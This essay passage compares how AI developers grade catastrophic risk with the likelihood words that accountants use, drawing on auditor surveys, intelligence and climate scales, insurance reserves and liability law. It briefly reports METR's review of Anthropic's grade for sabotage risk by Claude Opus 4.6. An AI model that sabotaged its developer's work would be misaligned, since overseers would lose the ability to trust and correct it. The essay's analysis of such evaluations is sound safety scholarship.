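In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it raised the grade from "very low" to "low" because of "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. So the grade rose at least partly because the company had become less sure of its estimate. Accountants judge separately how likely a loss is and whether anyone can estimate its size. Anthropic came closer to this in February, when it called the risk from novel weapons low and separately noted the substantial uncertainty. If one grade combines risk and uncertainty, a reader who sees only the grade can't tell which of them has increased.

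The grades have no stated time horizon either. The August report covers models that existed on July 15, 2026, but Anthropic does not grade the chance of a catastrophe within a set period, such as the next year. It expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

A grade that assumes working safeguards is also only as reliable as those safeguards. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it listed them among its protections in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The February grade therefore relied partly on a protection with a large gap, though this doesn't prove the grade was wrong, since most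 contractors presumably had no interest in weapons.

### Capability levels and safety cases

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, mainly grade what a model can do before they add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could open up unprecedented new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI separately judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for release.

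The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds in its tests to get some warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

Neither company's levels include a probability of harm, a time period or a confidence level. They are easier for an outsider to check than Anthropic's grades, though, because an outsider can test whether a model has a defined capability, but nobody can run an equivalent test of whether the remaining risk is "very low".

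Both companies also use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind reviews one before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. OpenAI introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. A safety case can include probabilities but does not have to. The format's main strength is that a critic can dispute a particular step, much as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's August argument.

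### Who checks the grades

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. It agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its grade of "very low" for automated research. Readers could not tell from Anthropic's wording that one of these grades had better support than the other.

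METR's access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR (2026) was not paid for its pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.2, and it signed off on the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. METR also gave its conclusions there in words rather than numbers. It was uncertain, but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

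Both companies loosened these arrangements in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

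Embedded evaluators can see much more than an outsider who reads a finished report. But METR has no standard for how much evidence justifies "very low", while a financial auditor can compare a contingency note with a published accounting standard.

| Document | What is graded | Scale | Who checks it | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Risk of catastrophic harm with safeguards in place | Words such as "very low" and "low" | METR, for some sections | Three to six months passing |
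| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability before safeguards, then whether the safeguards suffice | High, Critical | An internal advisory group; embedded assessors within an agreed scope | A new frontier model or an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability before safeguards | Critical capability levels, reached or not | Internal review bodies | A new model or a material gain in capability |
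| Model reports under the EU Code | Probability and severity of harm, and capability | The developer's choice of score, matrix or distribution | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, unless the developer justifies doing without | A serious incident, a near miss or a material change; normally six months at most for top models |

A reader might want to know whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model is more likely to help a novice make a known type of biological weapon. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Six months later, Anthropic graded its risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". From the wording alone, OpenAI's model seems far more dangerous.

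However, OpenAI graded the model without its safeguards, while Anthropic graded the risk that remained with filters, access controls and other protections in place. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry and gave it enhanced protection, so it might well have been High on OpenAI's scale too. OpenAI might have called its own remaining risk very low. To convert one grade into the other, a reader would need to know how much risk each company's safeguards remove, and neither grade includes that figure.

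## What the three likelihood words mean in numbers

The accounting categories would have a clear advantage over "low" and "very low" if people already agreed on what the accounting categories meant. The official definitions contain no percentages, but researchers have often asked the people who write, check and read company accounts to put numbers on the words.

### Where auditors draw the lines

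For *Judging the probability of a contingent loss* (1989), Harrison and Tomassini questioned 45 managers, principals and partners at the "Big 8" accounting firms. On average, these auditors thought a loss stopped being remote at a likelihood of 16 percent and became probable at 68 percent.

Under those cut-offs, a company with a 10 percent chance of losing a lawsuit would normally leave the suit out of its accounts. At 40 percent it would describe the suit in a note, and at 75 percent it would record a loss if it could estimate the amount.

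The 68 percent figure fits Deloitte's view that a "probable" loss must be more than slightly likelier than not. However, the auditors agreed less about that cut-off than about the lower one, even though the higher cut-off determines whether the company's profit falls. Their answers generally did not depend on the type of loss. Earlier research had put the boundary of "remote" significantly higher than 16 percent, so even the number the auditors agreed on more closely depends somewhat on the study.

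In *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations*, Aharony and Dotan (2004) found that managers and auditors gave very similar numbers for the likelihood words. Financial analysts, who use accounts rather than prepare them, were more conservative about both "remote" and "probable", which in accounting usually means quicker to acknowledge a possible loss. Aharony and Dotan warn that companies may therefore leave out losses that analysts would want to know about. An AI developer's managers would also be choosing words for outsiders who may interpret them differently.

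### The gap below "reasonably possible"

"Reasonably possible" should begin where "remote" ends, but people who see the phrase on its own read it very differently.

Shying, in *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, gave 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore a list of 20 phrases. All of them worked for one of the five largest accounting firms, at the level of manager or above. For each phrase, they wrote down the lowest percentage it could stand for. The averages were:

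| Phrase | Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| More likely than not | 54% | 57% | 57% |
| Reasonably possible | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Probable | 62% | 63% | 62% |

The auditors in Singapore set a higher minimum for "reasonably possible" than for "probable", which reverses the order of the accounting categories. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for "reasonably possible" in Malaysia. IAS 37 defines "probable" as "more likely than not", but the auditors did not treat the two phrases as synonyms.

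These auditors worked under standards based largely on the international ones. IAS 37 does not use "reasonably possible" as a threshold, so they may have had little reason to learn the phrase's special American meaning. But American lenders read it in much the same way. In *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, Capriotti and Waldrup (2005) asked 81 commercial loan officers at a regional US bank to mark the range of percentages that each term covers. The average ranges were 5 to 17 percent for "remote", 50 to 69 percent for "reasonably possible" and 66 to 85 percent for "probable", which leaves the space between 17 and 50 percent uncovered.

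Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, describe a 1992 study by Reimers that also found a range of uncertainty between "remote" and "reasonably possible" that neither phrase covered. Another researcher, Davidson, thought "reasonably possible" so close to "probable" that he suggested replacing it with a word such as "sometimes".

The 16 percent and 68 percent cut-offs don't contradict these results, because Harrison and Tomassini asked where one category stops and the next starts. An auditor answering that question has to assign every percentage to a category, while a lender reading a note has to infer a percentage from the phrase alone. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30 percent chance of losing a lawsuit. The chance is neither slight nor likely, so the company correctly writes "reasonably possible", but the average loan officer takes this to mean at least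 50 percent.

When Capriotti and Waldrup offered the loan officers five definitions for each phrase, 61 percent picked the official one for "remote", 32 percent for "reasonably possible" and 18 percent for "probable". Random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time.

Capriotti and Waldrup also tested whether the wording affected the loan officers' judgment. Each participant read about a manufacturer that wanted a loan, rated how risky it was, and then learned that it faced a possible loss from litigation. Some saw one of the accounting phrases, and others saw a matching range based on Reimers' results, such as "10% to 20%" for "remote". Risk ratings rose by an average of 1.38 points among those who saw a range and 0.87 among those who saw a phrase. For "remote", the increases were 0.90 points with the range and 0.36 with the word, although each of these groups had only about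 a dozen people.

Oddly, the lenders worried less about a "probable" loss than about a "reasonably possible" one. Some explained afterwards that they had assumed the company had already recorded the probable loss in its accounts. That is a sensible guess about a lawsuit, but if an AI developer called a catastrophe "probable" in a safety report, nobody would have recorded a loss. A reader used to financial statements might therefore find the word more reassuring than it should be.

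### How context and language change the numbers

The FASB intended the words to mean the same thing for every loss. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, tested this on audit managers by varying how common the event was in general. The managers attached a higher percentage to "probable" when the event was more common. So "probable" could mean a higher chance in a type of dispute that companies usually lose than in one they rarely lose.

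The size of the loss can matter too. In *Individual versus group-assisted audit evaluations* (Reckers and Schultz, 1978), 128 accounting students decided how likely a loss had to be before a company must disclose it. Their answers depended most on how material the loss was and how large the client was. *Auditor evaluation of loss contingencies* (Raghunandan, Grimlund and Schepanski, 1991) found something similar among 64 audit partners from six firms. When the partners decided what belonged in a footnote, they let one factor make up for another, although the standard implies that a loss must pass the likelihood threshold before anything else counts.

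It is reasonable to use a lower likelihood threshold for severe losses when deciding what to disclose. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5 billion deserves more space than a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000. But "reasonably possible" would then reflect a mixture of likelihood and severity. The single scores that the EU's code of practice allows, such as "moderate", have the same problem. The problem would be much worse for an AI catastrophe because of its severity.

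Language also affects how accountants interpret these words. Doupnik and Richter compared American accountants with German-speaking ones, some of whom read the phrases in English and some in German. The German speakers who read them in English differed significantly from the Americans on nine of 16 phrases, and put "remote" at a higher percentage. Translation added further differences. German accountants gave different meanings to *voraussichtlich* and *wahrscheinlich*, both of which translate "likely". An official translation of a likelihood word can therefore unintentionally shift the threshold.

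For *機率詞彙與審計判斷* ("Probability words and audit judgment"), 杜 and 王 (2005) asked 196 auditors in Taiwan to put numbers on 39 phrases. They compared some of the answers with those in Reimers' study. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the auditors in Taiwan scored about 0.50 and Reimers' participants 0.88. The auditors set different bad-debt allowances when a customer's default was "probable" than when it was "remote", but their own percentages for those words did not predict the amounts they chose.

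These studies suggest that the three terms have a limited shared meaning. Nearly everyone puts "remote" well below "probable", and most average readings of "remote" are below 20 percent. "Reasonably possible" is much less reliable. If an AI developer used it for a 20 or 30 percent risk, readers would probably think the risk was higher.

### Scales that fix the numbers

Other fields publish numerical definitions of their likelihood words. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which assigns percentages to seven levels of likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. Aviation regulators define likelihood words for failures in large aircraft by the probability per hour of flight.

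| Scale | "Remote" | "Likely" or "probable" |
|---|---|---|
| US auditors' average cut-offs, 1989 | Below 16% | Above 68% |
| ICD 203 | 1% to 5% | 55% to 80% |
| IPCC | Not on the scale | 66% to 100% |
| Aviation safety | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per flight hour | More than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

An aviation engineer can call a failure "probable" when it happens once in 50,000 hours of flight, whereas an accountant would not mention a lawsuit with a one in 50,000 chance of being lost. Both use the word correctly, because the aviation scale has to distinguish between events that an accountant would classify together as remote.

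ICD 203 and the IPCC also separate likelihood from confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence for an estimate. ICD 203 prohibits analysts from combining the two in one sentence. Such a rule would have made it harder for Anthropic to cite "increased uncertainty" as the reason for moving from "very low" to "low".

Readers often misjudge what such terms mean even when they have a published key. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports containing terms such as "very unlikely" and "likely". The volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term was meant to convey. Some had no key, some could consult the IPCC's table, and some saw the numerical range printed next to the term. Even those with the table tended to give estimates too close to 50 percent, so they took "very unlikely" to mean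 a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Printing the range in the sentence worked better. In 2014 Budescu and a larger team reported the same pattern in 24 countries.

A glossary at the back of an AI developer's risk report would therefore not be enough. If "remote" means less than 5 percent, the developer should print that figure each time it uses the word.

### Classifying a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe

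A few people at AI companies have published personal estimates that can serve as a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported. Anthropic has not adopted either estimate in its risk reports.

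The auditors' average cut-offs would split Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent into two categories. The end of humanity would be "remote" from 10 to 16 percent and "reasonably possible" from 16 to 25 percent. The loan officers would call 10 percent "remote", but they had no word for 25 percent. These comparisons leave aside whether accounting rules would cover such a risk at all.

An intelligence analyst following ICD 203 would call a 10 percent chance "very unlikely" and a 25 percent chance "unlikely", so neither end of the range is "remote". On the IPCC's scale, 10 percent is the top of "very unlikely", and anything slightly higher is only "unlikely". The colleague's estimate of "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, so taken literally it could belong in any of the three accounting categories.

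A developer could call a 10 percent risk "remote" and defend the choice with published research on how auditors use the word. An intelligence analyst who read that description would think the risk was 5 percent or less.

### Why an estimate needs a time period

Placing Amodei's estimate properly on any of the scales requires knowing the period it covers, which neither Nolan nor Semafor gives. Accountants usually don't need a period for a lawsuit because the company eventually wins, loses or settles, and "probable" refers to that outcome whenever it comes. The risk of AI catastrophe has no such end point, and a 10 percent chance by 2030 would be far more urgent than the same chance by 2130.

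Suppose the estimate means a 10 percent chance over 20 years, with the same risk *r* in each year. The chance of getting through all 20 years without a catastrophe is then 90 percent, so:

(1 − r)^20 = 0.90

r = 1 − 0.90^(1/20) ≈ 0.0053

A 10 percent risk over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year. The same 10 percent spread over five years would be about 2.1 percent a year, and spread over a century, about 0.1 percent a year. Confusing the risk for a whole period with the annual risk is a serious error, because a 10 percent risk every year adds up to a chance of about 88 percent over 20 years.

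The constant rate is a simplification. The danger might be concentrated in the few years when companies first build much more capable systems, or it might fall as safeguards improve. But the calculation is good enough to show how the choice of period changes the category:

| Scale | 10% over 20 years | The same risk per year (0.5%) | 25% over 20 years | The same risk per year (1.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
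| US auditors' average cut-offs | Remote | Remote | Reasonably possible | Remote |
| ICD 203 | Very unlikely | Below the scale, which starts at 1% | Unlikely | Remote |
| IPCC | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Unlikely | Extremely unlikely |

A company that assessed the risk of catastrophe once a year, alongside its annual accounts, could call it remote 20 times in a row while believing that the chance over the full 20 years was one in four. Each statement would be accurate for its own year, but readers would not know the total risk unless the company also gave a longer-term figure.

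The aviation scale goes further because it measures risk per hour. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so a 10 percent risk over 20 years is roughly six in 10 million per hour, which an aviation engineer would call "remote". The comparison is loose, since a flight hour exposes one aircraft and its passengers, while an hour of AI development may expose everyone. Aviation regulators also tolerate remote failures only if the consequences are moderate. A failure that would destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which means less than about one in a billion per flight hour. The AI risk in this example is about 600 times that limit.

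### The case for vague words

One argument for leaving the words undefined is that nobody knows enough to justify a number. Deloitte concludes that companies need to exercise judgment because there are no quantitative thresholds, and many lawyers would prefer to keep it that way. When the FASB proposed wider disclosure of loss contingencies, David Greenwald, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block, told Governance Intelligence that "litigation results are largely unpredictable". A lawyer who wrote "37 percent" would claim more precision than the evidence supports. The same objection applies even more strongly to estimates of human extinction, which has never happened.

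A published percentage can also help the other side in a lawsuit, which is the concern behind the exemption in IAS 37. Capriotti and Waldrup found differences between words and numbers, but they did not conclude that vague wording harmed the loan officers' decisions.

The worry about false precision is a good reason to avoid "37 percent", but not to avoid numbers altogether. A developer that is very unsure can give a wide range, such as 1 to 20 percent, which shows readers the uncertainty that the word "remote" hides. The concern about lawsuits mostly does not apply either, because no opposing party is waiting to use a general estimate of catastrophic risk in settlement talks. The estimate could still be used against the company after an accident, which may be one reason companies dislike giving it. US accounting already defines one likelihood phrase with a number. In the rules on deferred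 tax, "more likely than not" means more than 50 percent, as the Association of Corporate Counsel (2005) noted in slides for its annual meeting.

Vague words are also easier to interpret in one's own favor. In an experiment set in an accounting context, Piercey (2009), *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, people who had a reason to prefer one conclusion gave more biased assessments in words than in numbers, yet the assessments in words seemed easier to justify. Piercey's explanation is that someone who has called a bad outcome "somewhat possible" can later decide that the phrase meant something stronger. Fanning (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds*, argues that "at least reasonably possible" is so vague that a company may find it easy to justify leaving out even a lawsuit that it has a fairly high chance of losing.

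AI developers have an interest in concluding that their models are safe enough to release, so this evidence counts against letting them choose an undefined word. A company could also pick a convenient number. But if it wrote "below 1 percent over five years" in one report and "2 to 5 percent over five years" in the next, outsiders could see that its estimate had risen and ask why.

It may also help for a company to estimate the probability before choosing the word. Du and Stevens (2011), in *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5*, gave accounting students 11 percentages and asked them to choose the matching accounting phrase. The students were quite consistent, and changing the base rate did not affect which phrase they matched to a given number. Translating words into numbers is much less stable. Du and Stevens therefore recommend that auditors choose a number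 before a word, although experienced auditors may not behave like students. An AI developer could do the same with catastrophic risk, and publish the probability range and the period it covers along with the word.

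## What the categories assume about the event and the loser

Stating a probability and a time period would make a developer's risk report clearer, but the accounting categories might still not suit its risks. The definition of a loss contingency assumes that the condition that may cause the loss already exists and that the loss will fall on the company preparing the accounts. A lawsuit over last year's accident meets both assumptions, but a catastrophe involving a future AI model may meet neither.

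### Why accountants leave out future accidents

Any company might lose money next year to a fire, a recession or a product that nobody buys. As Deloitte explains, US rules forbid companies to accrue for such "general or unspecified business risks". For example, a company with a fleet of vehicles cannot accrue for injuries the vehicles might cause in the future, even if it can reasonably estimate the cost.

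Suppose a delivery company knows from long experience that its vans injure about 20 people a year, at an average cost of $50,000 each. On December 31 it can be nearly certain that accidents will cost it about $1 million next year, but it records none of that yet. The accidents will result from next year's driving, so their cost belongs in next year's accounts.

Before 1975, many companies that did not insure their buildings charged a sum against profit every year, much like an insurance premium. When a fire occurred, they charged the damage to the accumulated balance. FAS 5 ended this practice. The FASB pointed out that the balance offered no protection, because recording an expense does not set cash aside. A company that keeps a risk instead of insuring it will have good years and bad years, and the FASB wanted the accounts to show both as they happen.

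The FASB also decided that companies generally do not have to disclose that they lack insurance. A 1982 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, *FASB Statement No. 5*, criticized this as an overreaction, since a lack of insurance can affect whether a company survives. The criticism is persuasive and applies to AI developers too. Even if a company should not record a loss from a fire that has not happened, an investor may still want to know whether it is insured.

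### Why insurers cannot record a catastrophe in advance

Insurers had a stronger case than most companies for recording disaster losses early. In the early 1970s, several property and casualty insurers began deducting money from each year's profit for major losses they expected in later years, according to the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973). They reasoned that every premium includes an amount for rare disasters, and that an insurer that counts that amount as profit in a quiet year is reporting a gain on money it will need when a hurricane comes.

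FAS 5 barred these catastrophe reserves, and Deloitte calls the question one of the most controversial in the rules on loss contingencies. The rules give two reasons. First, insurers cannot reasonably estimate catastrophe losses over the relatively short periods their current policies cover. Second, if no catastrophe has happened by the date of the accounts, no asset has lost value and the insurer has not incurred a liability.

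Insurers disputed the point about estimation because they already used past catastrophes to set their prices. Suppose a hurricane that would cost an insurer $5 billion has a 2 percent chance of striking in any year. The average cost is $100 million a year, which the insurer should include in its premiums. But a single year's policies will cost it either nothing or $5 billion, so the average is useful for setting premiums but doesn't predict that year's loss well.

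The point about timing is harder to answer. If the policies expire at the end of the year without a hurricane, the insurer will never pay for hurricane damage under them, so a $100 million liability would be owed to nobody. Once a hurricane has struck, the insurer must accrue for the damage even before policyholders file claims, as long as the claims are probable and it can estimate them.

The ban may leave insurers less prepared. Cleary and Boutchee explain in *Reserving for Catastrophes* that US accounting and tax rules discourage insurers from accumulating funds for very unlikely disasters. When one happens, the insurer has to pay from its general surplus. In 2001 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, adopted a proposal for a voluntary, tax-deferred reserve for insurers to build up before a catastrophe. The industry-wide target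 was $40 billion, but the plan needed a change in federal tax law. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that as of 2004, insurers in all six European countries it studied could set up tax-deductible reserves for potential catastrophes.

The American proposal limited an insurer's reserve with a formula that might suit AI. The insurer multiplied its premiums for each type of policy by a fixed factor, such as 0.60 for homeowners' insurance or 0.01 for physical damage to cars, and added the results. An insurer with $100,000 of homeowners' premiums and $80,000 of premiums for car damage could therefore hold up to $60,800. It did not have to predict its own losses. An AI developer could similarly set money aside in proportion to its revenue or computing power while admitting that it cannot estimate the harm. But readers would learn nothing from this savings rule about how likely a catastrophe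 is.

### Claims that nobody has made yet

A condition can count as existing before anyone has sued. A company first asks whether a past event has exposed it to a possible loss. If so, it judges how likely someone is to make a claim, and then how likely the claim is to succeed.

Deloitte gives the example of a company under government investigation for illegal pricing in past sales. By the end of the year, the government has not filed charges or named a penalty, but the company must still judge whether charges are probable and, if they are, whether it would lose. The FASB observed that private claims often follow an official investigation, so the company may also have to consider other claimants.

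A company cannot infer from a lawsuit it expects that a condition exists. Even if an AI developer is certain that somebody will sue it over a serious accident within the next ten years, it has no loss contingency to classify until it can identify a past event that the suit would concern.

### Four AI cases

Suppose a model gives a user dangerous medical advice in December, and the user follows it and is seriously injured. The harmful output is an existing condition, even if the developer first hears of the injury in January.

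A developer with hundreds of millions of users can also assume that some of last year's outputs caused injuries that nobody has reported. Accountants call claims for such injuries "incurred but not reported", and companies must accrue for them if the loss is probable and they can estimate it. Asbestos companies have based such estimates on years or decades of settlement history. AI developers have a much shorter record, so they would probably have more trouble estimating the loss than showing that it arose from an existing condition.

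**Stolen model weights not yet misused.** Suppose thieves copy a powerful model's weights in November, and by the end of the year nobody has found any sign of their use. This is arguably an existing condition, because the theft and any carelessness that allowed it have already happened. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think it plausible that developers should have a legal duty to secure the weights of high-risk models. If a court recognized such a duty, a future victim could sue the developer over the November theft. The developer also cannot undo the theft, so whether it faces a loss depends on what other people do.

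However, nobody has been injured yet. A person usually has no negligence claim until the carelessness has hurt them, and here someone would have to commit another crime before that happened. On this view, the stolen weights are like the delivery company's vans, which are dangerous but haven't yet hit anyone.

The argument for an existing condition seems stronger here, because the developer has lost control of the weights, whereas the delivery company still controls its vans. But this would rarely lead to disclosure. No victim exists who could be aware of a claim, so the developer would have to disclose the theft only if it considered a claim probable. Deloitte thinks "probable" requires a likelihood of at least 70 percent. A developer that saw a 30 percent chance of serious misuse could therefore leave the theft out of its contingency note, unless the omission would make the accounts misleading.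 California's SB 53 would not fill this gap, because its provision on stolen weights counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results.

**A released model found to have dangerous capabilities.** Suppose a developer releases a model in October and discovers in December that it can give expert help with building a biological weapon. The model resembles a defective product, and accountants treat product defects as loss contingencies. It has already been released, and it had the capability from the start.

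The discovery would also help a future plaintiff. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a court may excuse a company if it could not have foreseen that someone would misuse its product. A developer that has found the capability in its own tests can hardly make that argument about later misuse.

The opposing argument is that a capability isn't necessarily a defect. A model that is highly capable in biology may be working as its developer intended. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can add filters or withdraw it, so any later harm depends partly on how the developer operates the model in the meantime. That makes the risk look more like a general business risk.

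This argument is much weaker if the developer has published the weights, because it cannot recall them. Published weights are therefore closer to stolen ones, even though the developer chose to release them.

FAS 5 gives some support for counting a dangerous model as an existing condition. In the excerpts that the PCAOB reproduces, the FASB describes an asset that was uninsured on the date of the accounts as a loss contingency existing on that date, so an exposure can qualify before anything goes wrong. But a company has to disclose a contingency only when it is at least reasonably possible that a loss "may have been incurred", and an uninsured asset causes no loss while it is undamaged. On this reading, a company would not have to disclose a dangerous model even though the model counts as an existing condition.

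A model that has not been trained cannot have harmed anyone, even if the developer has already bought the chips, hired the researchers and announced the release date. Accountants would not accept the developer's commitment to the project as a reason to report the risk now, however high the risk. They do not let a company accrue for the cost of a new law before its enactment, for example, even when the company thinks the law will probably pass.

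| Case | Existing condition? | Could a loss to others already have happened? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output already produced | Yes | Yes | Classify by likelihood and amount |
| Stolen weights, no known misuse | Probably | Only if misuse has gone unnoticed | Disclose only if a claim is probable |
| Released model with dangerous capabilities | Arguable; stronger if the weights are public | Only if misuse has gone unnoticed | Usually no disclosure in the note |
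| Model not yet trained | No | No | No disclosure in the note |

The existing-condition requirement therefore works well for incidents but badly for catastrophic risk. Many of the most serious warnings about AI concern models more capable than today's, and the accounting rules most clearly exclude risks from those models. A developer that used the likelihood categories in a safety report would have to drop the requirement and cover the models it plans to train.

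### When the harm is larger than the company

Even if a catastrophe met the existing-condition requirement, the accounts would measure only what it cost the company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 trillion in harm. Such a sum is not fanciful. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The expected harm to everyone is:

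1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion a year

The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The other $190 billion falls on the public. More generally:

maximum expected company loss = probability × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

With a 1 percent annual chance, the company's share falls quickly as the harm grows:

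| Harm | Expected harm per year | Most the company can expect to lose per year | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | 5% |

A $2 trillion catastrophe and a $20 trillion one would both wipe out an investment in this company, so an investor has no financial reason, based on this holding alone, to distinguish them. A contingency note about the company's own loss could therefore be accurate without showing a tenfold difference in harm. This problem is separate from the fact that a 1 percent chance would normally count as remote.

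Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. According to Friedman, this leaves victims without full compensation and the company with too little financial reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would be well worth buying, because it would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $100 billion a year. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about its own losses would turn it down.

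The true figure could be lower than $10 billion, because the calculation assumes that the victims win and collect everything the company has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to show that a particular model caused their injuries. Judges also sometimes limit damages that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate".

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. The company's owners would lose everything, including their lives, so its managers have strong reasons to avoid extinction that are unrelated to damages. Those reasons may influence what the company does, but an accountant cannot measure them.

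### How much insurers could cover

Insurance could bring some of the missing harm into the accounts. A developer cannot accrue for a future catastrophe, but the premium it pays to insure against one reduces its profit this year. If the insurer charged more for riskier models, investors would see part of the risk as an ordinary cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that premiums might influence companies more reliably than the remote prospect of lawsuits.

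But enough insurance may not exist for the largest harms. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. A premium that only matched the expected harm in the example would be $200 billion a year, a fifth of the company's value. The insurer would also need access to $20 trillion in the year of the catastrophe.

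Governments could require developers to carry insurance for losses greater than their own assets. This would help with losses somewhat above that level, but insurers usually cap what they will pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers might find AI catastrophe impossible to insure because its size is so uncertain and has no precedent. Catastrophe bonds, which pass such losses to investors, could add some coverage.

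Anthropic's warning is useful to investors, who learn that the company could face a ruinous loss without adequate cover. It is also one of the few places where a developer acknowledges in a securities filing that the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for. But Anthropic does not say how much cover it has or how large an incident would exceed it.

### Moving more of the harm onto developers

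If the law made developers pay for more of the harm they cause, their accounts would come closer to showing the total harm to society. One way is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took all reasonable care. US courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they are reluctant to add others.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would apply strict liability to frontier AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its bill covers events, or a series of harms over 12 months, that involve at least one of the following:

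- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- serious injury to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- $1 billion or more in property damage.

A developer that released a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use, including harm from modified versions. Under such a law, a company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful, so after a catastrophe it would have to classify a loss as probable more often.

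Strict liability would raise the company's expected loss, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the victims of the $20 trillion catastrophe would have a 40 percent chance of winning under negligence law, so that the company's expected loss is $4 billion a year. Strict liability might raise that to the full $10 billion, but the public would still bear an expected loss of $190 billion a year.

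The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. The main objection to making developers pay for all the harm their models cause is that they do not capture all the benefits, so they might abandon some work that does more good than harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this risk seriously and leave open the right mix of strict liability and negligence.

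Strict liability would also give developers less reason to keep their risk estimates vague. Under negligence law, a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for a future plaintiff, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers will investigate less as a result. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Such documents would be less damaging to the company that wrote them if plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness.

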